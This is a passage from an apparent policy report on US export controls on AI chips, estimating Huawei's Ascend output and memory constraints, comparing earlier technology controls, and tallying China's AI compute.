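Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about a third slower on paper than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei probably accepted the slower speed because a wafer of 950s provides twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs. It could use large dies in the 910C because many of them reportedly came from TSMC, where yields are much higher.

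SMIC's true yields are not public, but processors don't seem to be the main limit on production in 2026. At the yield in the table, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 4,000 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even at a 10% yield, the Ascends would need less than a quarter of that capacity.

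SMIC built this capacity partly because the equipment controls have gaps. Patel and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, found that in 2025 ASML could still sell China a deep ultraviolet machine good enough to make this class of chip. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. HBM is made by stacking layers of memory, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If 97% of layers had no defects, 78% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 69% of twelve-layer stacks would.

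CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces plenty of ordinary memory but had shipped little HBM by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They also noted that CXMT was not on the main US trade blacklist, had stockpiled years' worth of tools, and could still buy advanced equipment from Japan to connect the layers of a stack. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028.

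Huawei has responded to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, similar to what phones use. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but bandwidth matters less for processing a user's prompt than for generating the answer. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for another version, the 950DT. According to Patel and colleagues, slower memory of this kind is unsuitable for reinforcement learning on leading models and for serving them at scale.

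### Packaging and larger systems

China is stronger in packaging than in any other step of chipmaking. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged foreign chips for decades, and most of the machines for the newest techniques fall outside US controls. Huawei relies heavily on packaging. In its roadmap, it promises a fourfold gain in chip performance by 2028, but SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Using larger dies or more of them makes each failure more expensive.

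Huawei also links more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. SemiAnalysis calculates that five times as many chips more than make up for each being a third as fast as a Blackwell. Huawei's next system will hold 8,192 chips, but distant chips will have to share connections that can become congested. Supply would also remain a problem, because even if Huawei put every 950DT it makes in 2026 into these larger systems, it could build only about 39 of them.

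### Software

Nvidia's CUDA software is more than a decade older than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Huawei has had to send engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their training code to CANN. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Running models on Chinese chips is easier than training them, but still awkward. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that Huawei's version of a popular program for serving models has only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that these vary between releases. AI coding tools offer limited help. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) reports that language models almost never write a working low-level Ascend program on the first try, partly because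 their training data contains so little code of this kind.

The software gap should shrink as more customers use Huawei's chips, because each large customer finds faults that Huawei can fix. Huawei has also published much of the code for CANN, its chip software, and the Ascend 950 has new circuits that support the way Nvidia's CUDA organises work. Engineers can improve software without EUV machines, so this gap will probably close sooner than the manufacturing gap.

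### How many chips Huawei makes

Because memory is the main limit, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory can support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 121,000 |
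| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 871,000 |

The H100e column multiplies each count by the chip's rated performance, and the total is very close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in the same year equal 23 million H100e. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, or at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips.

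The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result speculative. But leaving out the HBM smuggled in 2026 would lower the total by only about 5%.

On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 121,000 H100e, or 0.5% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects this to rise to almost 1 million H100e in 2028, which would still be about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The gap is the product of two ratios:

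| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM | Nvidia's lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× |

In this projection, China's memory makers catch up quickly, but Nvidia's chips improve so much faster than Huawei's that the total gap only halves. More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it would now. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

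Huawei looks somewhat better in memory bandwidth, where its share would be about 3% in 2028, but memory bandwidth helps inference more than training.

### Foreign dies and foreign memory

So much of Huawei's output up to 2025 used foreign parts that it is a poor measure of what China can make on its own. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

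Huawei got the dies through Sophgo, a Chinese company that ordered them from TSMC as if they were for its own use. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and estimates the purchases at roughly $500 million. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging. TSMC says it followed the rules. It stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

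Most of the foreign memory arrived legally. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, after months of press reports that controls were coming. In those few weeks, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. China's total stockpile reached 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Some HBM arrived later on non-working chips, apparently so that Chinese companies could remove and reuse it.

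Foreign HBM accounts for about 43% of the compute in the 2026 estimate. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during 2026, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of that year. Output in 2027 will be the first good test of what Huawei can produce with mostly Chinese parts.

### Other forecasts and Huawei's roadmap

Forecasts for 2026 vary widely, mainly because of different assumptions about memory:

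| Forecast | Published | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, central case | December 2025 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | December 2025 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | September 2025 | more than 5 million |

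The lowest forecast leaves out the 950PR, which needs no HBM. The Council's report, also by McGuire, adds a high case of 4 million chips for 2027 and finds that even this would equal 2% of Nvidia's compute.

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis now put Huawei's output for the year at about 800,000, although foreign parts explain much of the difference. The forecasts for 2028 could easily be too low as well. But even if Huawei made four times as much as Epoch AI expects it to make with Chinese HBM, its output would be only about 4% of Nvidia's.

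Under Huawei's own roadmap, its AI chips would remain years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 960 should arrive in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each twice as fast as the one before. The 970 would roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. In 2030, Huawei plans to start stacking one processor die on top of another in its AI chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would raise density without better lithography, but low yield makes it difficult because both dies must work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, so both dies would work in only about 1% of random pairs. Huawei is practising on phone chips, where about half of the pairs would work.

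### The Horinger data centre

Builders began clearing land for Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and chip specifications to estimate that by August 2026 the site had 170 megawatts of power for computing and held Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Another building should bring the total to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s by the end of the year.

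In November, Epoch AI put Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest US site. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which would put Horinger's share slightly over 5%.

Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.8 for the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra, but China can supply the extra electricity, so power isn't what limits Horinger's size. Repeating the GPT-6 Astra run at Horinger would take much longer than the theoretical estimate of about nine months at the same utilisation, because the 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format assumed for that run. Training with 16-bit numbers would roughly double the time.

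### Training on Chinese chips, or only running on them

News reports often describe a model as "running on Huawei". This can mean that the developer trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, or only that customers can use it on them. The difference matters because inference is much easier than training to move to Chinese chips.

Until recently, training on Chinese chips was rare. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Huawei later trained its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips.

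The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a large run comes from Meituan, a food delivery and local services company. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, the small piece of text a model processes at a time, and Meituan trained it on about 35 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, each active parameter needs six operations per token:

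6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests that it used the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham calculates that the run would take about 33 days with 50,000 of those chips. Meituan's account is therefore believable, though the company hasn't published the chips' utilisation or the time lost to failures.

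LongCat's training run was still far smaller than a frontier run. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 160 times as many operations, which would take Meituan's cluster more than 14 years at the pace it trained LongCat.

DeepSeek's V4 is a less clear case. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but did not make clear which part. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper, describes a method for overlapping communication with calculation that DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The paper reports speed gains from this method only for inference, and DeepSeek released only the Nvidia version of the code. The paper also uses Nvidia's names for parts of the chip when it explains calculations that occur only in training, which suggests that much of the training ran on Nvidia hardware.

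According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek could use these to serve its customers and do much of its later training, in which a model mostly generates and scores answers. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models in this kind of later training on a large system of Huawei Ascend chips. None of this shows that DeepSeek did V4's main training run on Huawei chips.

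Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. *GLM-5* (2026), its paper with Tsinghua University, says the model is "full-stack adapted" to seven kinds of Chinese chip, including Huawei's. The section on this adaptation covers only how to run the finished model, by compressing it to fit on one Huawei Ascend server, speeding up its calculations and scheduling users' requests. The section on training infrastructure doesn't name the hardware. The developers report trying a CUDA component in reinforcement learning, which points to Nvidia chips for at least some of that work.

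| Model | Use of Chinese chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5 | Training | Reports about iFLYTEK |
| Pangu Ultra | Training | Huawei's account |
| LongCat-2.0 | Training | Meituan's account, which Cunningham finds plausible |
| DeepSeek V4 | Running, and perhaps some training | DeepSeek's paper and Reuters |
| GLM-5 | Running | Zhipu's paper |

A frontier run on Ascends is possible in principle, but it would take a large part of Huawei's output. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's best Blackwells does as much training in practice as eight to ten Ascends. Matching GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwells would take 800,000 to 1 million Ascends, more than Huawei will make with HBM in 2026. Stretching the run from three months to nine would cut the number to about 300,000. Beijing could perhaps assemble that many for one developer, but other developers would have to wait.

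### Do export controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that export controls give Huawei a protected market. If Nvidia could sell freely, most Chinese developers would buy from it, and Huawei would have few demanding customers. Without Nvidia, those developers have to put up with Huawei's software, and their complaints help Huawei improve it. Their orders also give investors a reason to fund chip factories.

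The timing partly supports this argument. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company.

But China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. A 2017 national plan named hardware as one of the country's main weaknesses in AI, and Huawei had the 910A chip two years later. The Chinese government also protects Huawei by limiting purchases from Nvidia and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress*, by increasingly requiring companies to adopt Chinese chips. American chip sales would not necessarily have ended that protection.

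More importantly, extra customers can't help Huawei much while it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. This suggests that Chinese officials also saw memory as the most urgent problem.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that, with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs (about 3.9 million H100e) in 2026. That is more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of actual output, a gap equal to about a year and a half of growth at 2.5× a year by the delay formula. SemiAnalysis favours strict controls, and its calculation assumes that nothing else would have run short, so the true effect is probably smaller. Even so, extra demand from a protected market seems unlikely to have made up for a loss of this size by 2026.

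The critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s. New factories take years to build, and current investment could greatly increase supply. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be up to 20 times its 2026 output, but at most 18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028. Nobody can say how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Controls on chipmaking equipment began under the first Trump administration, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the AI chip controls of October 2022 have never been in force without them.

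Chip controls alone probably encourage buyers in China to switch to Chinese-made chips, while controls on equipment and memory limit that switch. If the United States kept the chip controls but let the equipment and memory controls weaken, Huawei would have customers and be able to supply them.

### What market shares can show

Both sides cite Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that it had dropped to 50%, from about 90% before the controls. The drop shows that Nvidia has lost business, but not that China has replaced its chips.

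Suppose Nvidia sells 900,000 chips in China and Chinese companies sell 100,000. If a ban then cuts Nvidia's sales to 100,000, the Chinese companies' share rises from 10% to 50%, even though Chinese factories make no more chips than before and buyers get 80% fewer. A boom in Chinese production could raise the share by the same amount, so we need the total number of chips sold to tell which happened.

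Comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia also depend on what one counts. Huawei's 2026 output is a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4% by compute. Sales figures for China leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they overstate how much developers depend on Huawei. They also combine chips for training with chips for inference. Huawei could win most of the Chinese market by selling chips that run chatbots while the leading developers kept training on Nvidia chips.

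Chinese chip companies' combined share can also be misleading, because developers can't easily use different companies' chips together. Cambricon, one of Huawei's rivals, shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, but these use different software and connections from Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several makers' chips. Developers can still use smaller suppliers' chips for experiments and inference, which frees Ascends for the largest training runs.

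## What earlier technology controls achieved

The US controls on AI chips are only four years old, so nobody knows yet how good Chinese substitutes will become or how long the smuggling routes will stay open. Governments have restricted other technologies for longer, and in five earlier cases most buyers eventually found another source, but some paid far more, waited years or accepted something worse.

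### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From the late 1940s until 1994, the United States and its allies used an informal committee called CoCom to limit what they sold to communist countries. According to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, the early lists of restricted goods covered almost everything, and later ones concentrated on high technology such as computers.

CoCom had no treaty, and only the United States, of its 17 members, controlled re-exports, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Western companies wanted to sell to the East, and smugglers supplied it with mainframes and even supercomputers. To keep Britain in the system, Washington let it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling sales of faster ones. Members could also ask for exceptions, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study for the US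 Congress, lists the computer sales that CoCom approved as exceptions.

Nobody measured the effect of the Cold War controls well. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites James Noren, a CIA economist, who wrote that the agency was "consistently bearish" about the controls. The United States often failed to get its allies to cooperate, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. The 1979 study reported that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much.

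The controls may have held back Soviet computing more than these judgements suggest. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. It is hard to say how much of this lag came from the controls rather than from Soviet factories and planning. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet technology policy.

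CoCom's controls were also more effective because the two blocs traded little with each other, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* Today's controls lack that advantage because China assembles much of the world's electronics. A National Academies study found that even under CoCom, many of the most serious losses of technology to the Soviet bloc came through espionage, which export controls can't prevent.

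### Communications satellites

In March 1999 the United States began regulating exports of commercial communications satellites as weapons. Congress had ordered the change because it feared that American companies were helping China improve its rockets. The rules applied to buyers everywhere, so a satellite operator in an allied country also needed State Department approval.

European companies could already build comparable satellites. In 2003 the operator Arabsat ordered two from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared American export restrictions, according to The Space Review. China developed its own satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

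American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell from 61% in 2000 to 41% in 2005, according to industry association figures in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). For communications satellites alone, the same association put the share at 45% in 2000, down from a ten-year average of 75%. Flight International reports that American companies won 13 orders that year and European companies won 16, which also gives 45%. A single year's share is weak evidence, because it would have been 52% if American companies had won two of the European orders.

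The cause is also disputed. The State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The Aerospace Industries Association, which wanted looser rules, estimated that the controls cost American satellite makers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009 (SpacePolicyOnline, *AIA*). That total is probably too high if it counts every lost sale, but Arabsat's decision shows the rules drove some customers away.

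The U.S. government moved most commercial satellites back to the looser Commerce Department rules in 2014. By then, American companies' European rivals had been receiving extra orders for 15 years. One trade expert had already described the lost market share as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough For U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

### Xeon chips and the Sunway TaihuLight

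The closest precedent for controls on AI chips began in August 2014, when the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and the department refused. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reports that the government had blacklisted four Chinese institutions because their machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, had allegedly been used for "nuclear explosive activities".

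Tianhe-2 was then the fastest supercomputer in the world. According to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*, its owners had planned to double its size in 2015, again with Intel chips, to a peak of 110 petaflops (110 million billion operations per second).

In June 2016 China unveiled another supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, with a peak of 125 petaflops. It used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors and ranked first in the world. Tianhe-2 got its upgrade only in 2018, with Chinese accelerators, and reached about 100 petaflops. The refusal therefore delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by about three years but China's largest supercomputer by only about one.

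The refusal plausibly gave an existing Chinese chip programme more money and a second customer, since Tianhe-2's owners now needed Chinese parts too. Many people concluded that it had pushed China into making its own chips, but the TaihuLight debuted only 14 months after news of the refusal, and designing and producing a new processor and building a machine of this size takes much longer. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* also noted in 2015 that Chinese chips already ran several supercomputers.

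With the TaihuLight, China showed it could replace tens of thousands of American chips in a single machine. But the government needed only one such machine and did not have to make a profit on it. The United States had also blacklisted only four institutions, whereas today's controls cover the whole country and much of the equipment for making chips. Huawei now has good designs but too little manufacturing capacity and memory.

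### Japan's chemicals for South Korean chipmakers

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its rules on three chemicals that South Korean companies need to make chips and displays. Japanese exporters, which had used general licences covering many shipments, now had to apply for a licence for each shipment.

South Korea bought 91.9% of its imported photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, from Japan that year, according to Zafar's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry*. But Makioka and Zhang (2024) found that Japanese exports fell sharply for only one of the three chemicals, hydrogen fluoride. South Korean companies shifted some of their purchases to Belgium, the United States and Taiwan.

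Some of those new sources were probably Japanese companies. JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker, said it could supply Korean customers from its plant in Belgium, and Tokyo Ohka had a plant in South Korea, according to Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers*. The Japanese rules covered goods that left Japan, so a company with a factory elsewhere could keep supplying its Korean customers.

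Japan soon loosened the rules. *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) reported that in December 2019 Japan again allowed licences for three years' supply of photoresist. Japan lifted the remaining restrictions in 2023. By early 2021 the newspaper Nikkei had reported serious damage to Japanese suppliers as Korean companies learned to make the materials themselves. A year later it reported that this progress had stalled and that imports from Japan were rising again, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. South Korean companies apparently went back to their old suppliers once they could, at least for the materials hardest to make.

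Japan never tried to cut South Korea off completely, so this case offers little evidence of what a near-monopoly supplier could achieve with a full ban.

### Chips for Russia's war

The controls on Russia since 2022 provide the best measurements of leakage. In *Trade Sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues used Russian customs records to compare banned goods with similar goods that Russia could still buy. Western bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55%, while imports of the same goods from friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose by almost 150%.

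The customs records list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. Nearly all of the increase in imports from friendly countries was goods made elsewhere, and about two thirds of the increase was goods made in countries that had banned the sale. Russia was therefore mostly buying the same Western products through intermediaries.

Rerouting made up for only about half of the loss. Total imports of banned products fell by 27% through 2023, relative to other products. Russian companies that had relied on these imports lost 14% of their sales, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

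These figures cover all banned goods. Estimates for military components conflict. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows 50 kinds of goods that Russia needs for weapons and finds that the value of these imports has fallen by more than half. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for 73% of such products.

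The studies conflict partly because they count trade differently. Emlinger and Lefebvre give every product category equal weight, so a category worth $1 million counts as much as one worth $1 billion. Risinger and colleagues add up dollars, but they rely on exporting countries' reports, which they acknowledge miss some of the trade. The true fall is probably less than half.

In 2021, the Netherlands was the main source of the chips Russia most needs for precision weapons, supplying about $20 million worth a month. That figure jumped to $63 million in December, apparently because Russia was stocking up before the invasion. Hong Kong then became the largest supplier, but its shipments hardly replace the Dutch ones. Western companies still made more than half of all the chips Russia imported in the first nine months of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Most of Russia's War Chips Are Made by US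 and European Companies* (2024).

Central Asia supplied few advanced chips directly to Russia, despite the attention it attracted. Kazakhstan's exports of these chips to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, according to The Edge Singapore. Over the same period, direct sales from the European Union, the United States, Japan and Britain were about $100 million below their earlier average, so Kazakhstan replaced less than 4% of the loss.

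Russia also pays more. Three studies measure this differently:

| Study | Comparison | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods from countries without sanctions, before and after the invasion | 122% more |
| Bank of Finland | Controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia, 2021 to 2024 | 87% more, against 9% for other buyers |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia paid China in 2025, compared with China's other customers | about 300% more |

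The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) reported the Bank of Finland's figures. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, note that Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, so sanctions don't explain all of the 300%. They also find that the premium across all of Russia's suppliers was below 50% for most of the war. All of these figures are approximate, because average prices can also rise when a buyer chooses better products.

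When prices rise, a country can spend more on chips but receive fewer of them. Russia's chip imports rose from $1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2021 to $2.45 billion in the same months of 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stymied by the West, Russia is getting critical semiconductors from mainland China*. If chip prices had risen by 122%, Russia would have received almost 40% fewer chips.

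Threats against intermediaries can close a supply route quickly. In July 2024, the US Treasury reportedly warned India's banks that they could face penalties for handling sales of controlled electronics to Russia. Indian exports to Russia of one group of these electronics fell from $137 million in August to $7 million in September. Chinese suppliers have been much harder to deter.

### What controls cost American suppliers

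Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) estimated American suppliers' losses from export controls in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to send certain goods to. The researchers matched the Chinese names on these lists with a database of suppliers and customers. They then compared American companies whose customers had been listed with companies of similar size, in the same industry, that exported to other Chinese customers.

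The stock market analysis covers 156 American suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. After a listing, an affected supplier's shares fell about 2.5% more than general market movements would predict. This reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, and the combined value of all the suppliers by about $130 billion. Over the next three years, affected suppliers had 8.6% lower revenue and 6.6% lower employment than similar companies, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

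The suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they had lost. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on the lists, probably because they feared those companies would pass the goods on.

The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, not an annual cost. A few very large companies probably account for much of it, since a 2.5% loss of $857 million implies an average company worth about $34 billion. The result also applies poorly to Nvidia in 2026, because Nvidia has more orders than chips, while most of these suppliers lost sales they couldn't replace.

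The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, though that doesn't show whether the replacements were as good. Non-American companies that already supplied them earned more. For example, Chinese chipmakers bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those sales as well.

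*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses. The government had proposed to control 77 product categories but then left out 18. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported the products left out.

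Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and total imports fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not replace the lost American supply. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in those fields.

This is the strongest evidence here that export controls can encourage innovation in the target country. But patents are a better measure of effort than of working products, and imports stayed low even as patents rose. The government also chose which products to leave out partly based on their military importance, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

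### How AI chips compare

Four features explain much of the difference between these cases:

| Case | Other suppliers | Pace of the technology | What the buyer needed | Cooperation among exporting countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc computers | Several Western countries | Fast | Individual machines, some of them to copy | Broad but loose |
| Satellites | Europe, later China | Slow | One or two at a time | None |
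| Xeon chips | Chinese designers | Fast | Tens of thousands for one machine | None |
| Chip chemicals | Japanese plants abroad and a few others | Slow | A steady supply | None |
| Russia's military chips | Many makers and distributors | Slow, since old chips often suffice | A small number per weapon | Broad, but without China |
| AI chips | Very few outside TSMC | Very fast | Tens of thousands per cluster | Partial, sometimes late |

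AI chips differ most from satellites in the number of suppliers. Arabsat could turn to Astrium, but a Chinese developer that Nvidia refuses can't buy similar chips from a European company. Huawei is the main alternative, and its output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power.

Controls on AI chips also benefit from how quickly the chips go out of date. A ten-year-old chip can still guide a missile, so Russia's stockpiles stay useful and its suppliers can sell it almost any version. A leading AI chip is useful for frontier training for about four years. A country that copies one faces the same problem as the Soviet planners, whose IBM machines were out of date when they arrived.

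Weapons also need far fewer chips than training clusters. Suppose a missile needs 200 chips at $20 each. Paying four times as much raises the cost of its chips from $4,000 to $16,000, which hardly matters for a weapon that costs $1 million. For a training cluster, the chips are the largest single cost. Before the war, Russia bought about $240 million of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands each year. The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra cost about $7.6 billion, more than 30 times as much.

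Moving that many AI chips is also hard to hide, whereas a smuggler could carry the chips for several missiles in a suitcase. Nvidia's 72-chip racks weigh about 1.36 tonnes each, so 100,000 Blackwells in those racks would weigh almost 1,900 tonnes.

Exporters cooperate better than they did on satellites or Xeons, but there are still gaps. The Netherlands and Japan control some chipmaking equipment, but often later than the United States does. Countries such as Malaysia, like Turkey and India in the Russian case, don't make the restricted product, but their companies can profit from passing it on or renting it out. India's sudden drop in exports suggests that American pressure can work on such countries when they have more to lose than to gain.

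The measured cuts suggest roughly how long imperfect controls might delay a developer. If supply falls by 27%, as it did for banned goods in Russia, the delay formula gives about four months at 2.5× annual growth. The 55.4% fall after the 2007 rule gives about 11 months. A Chinese developer could lose more because so few companies make AI chips.

A country under chip export controls could lose less than the targets of earlier controls did, because it can use AI chips without importing them. A missile's chips have to be inside the missile, and a factory needs its chemicals on site, but a training cluster can be in another country. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad is meant to close this gap, but none of the earlier cases shows whether such a rule can work.

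A temporary leak of chips also has longer-lasting effects for AI than for weapons. Russia uses up its missiles and needs more chips to replace them, but a developer keeps a trained model after losing the chips.

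## China's total computing power and how far its models lag

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use AI chips equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, roughly a seventh of the world's total. The United States had about five times as much computing power. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay formula gives a lag of almost two years for a gap of that size. Yet on most careful measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only four to eight months.

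### Adding up the chips

The 2.8 million figure comes from ChinaTalk, which estimated each source of compute separately. It counted legal imports and Chinese-made chips by chip model. For smuggled and rented chips, it ran simulations that drew each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range.

| Source | H100e | Range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
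| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

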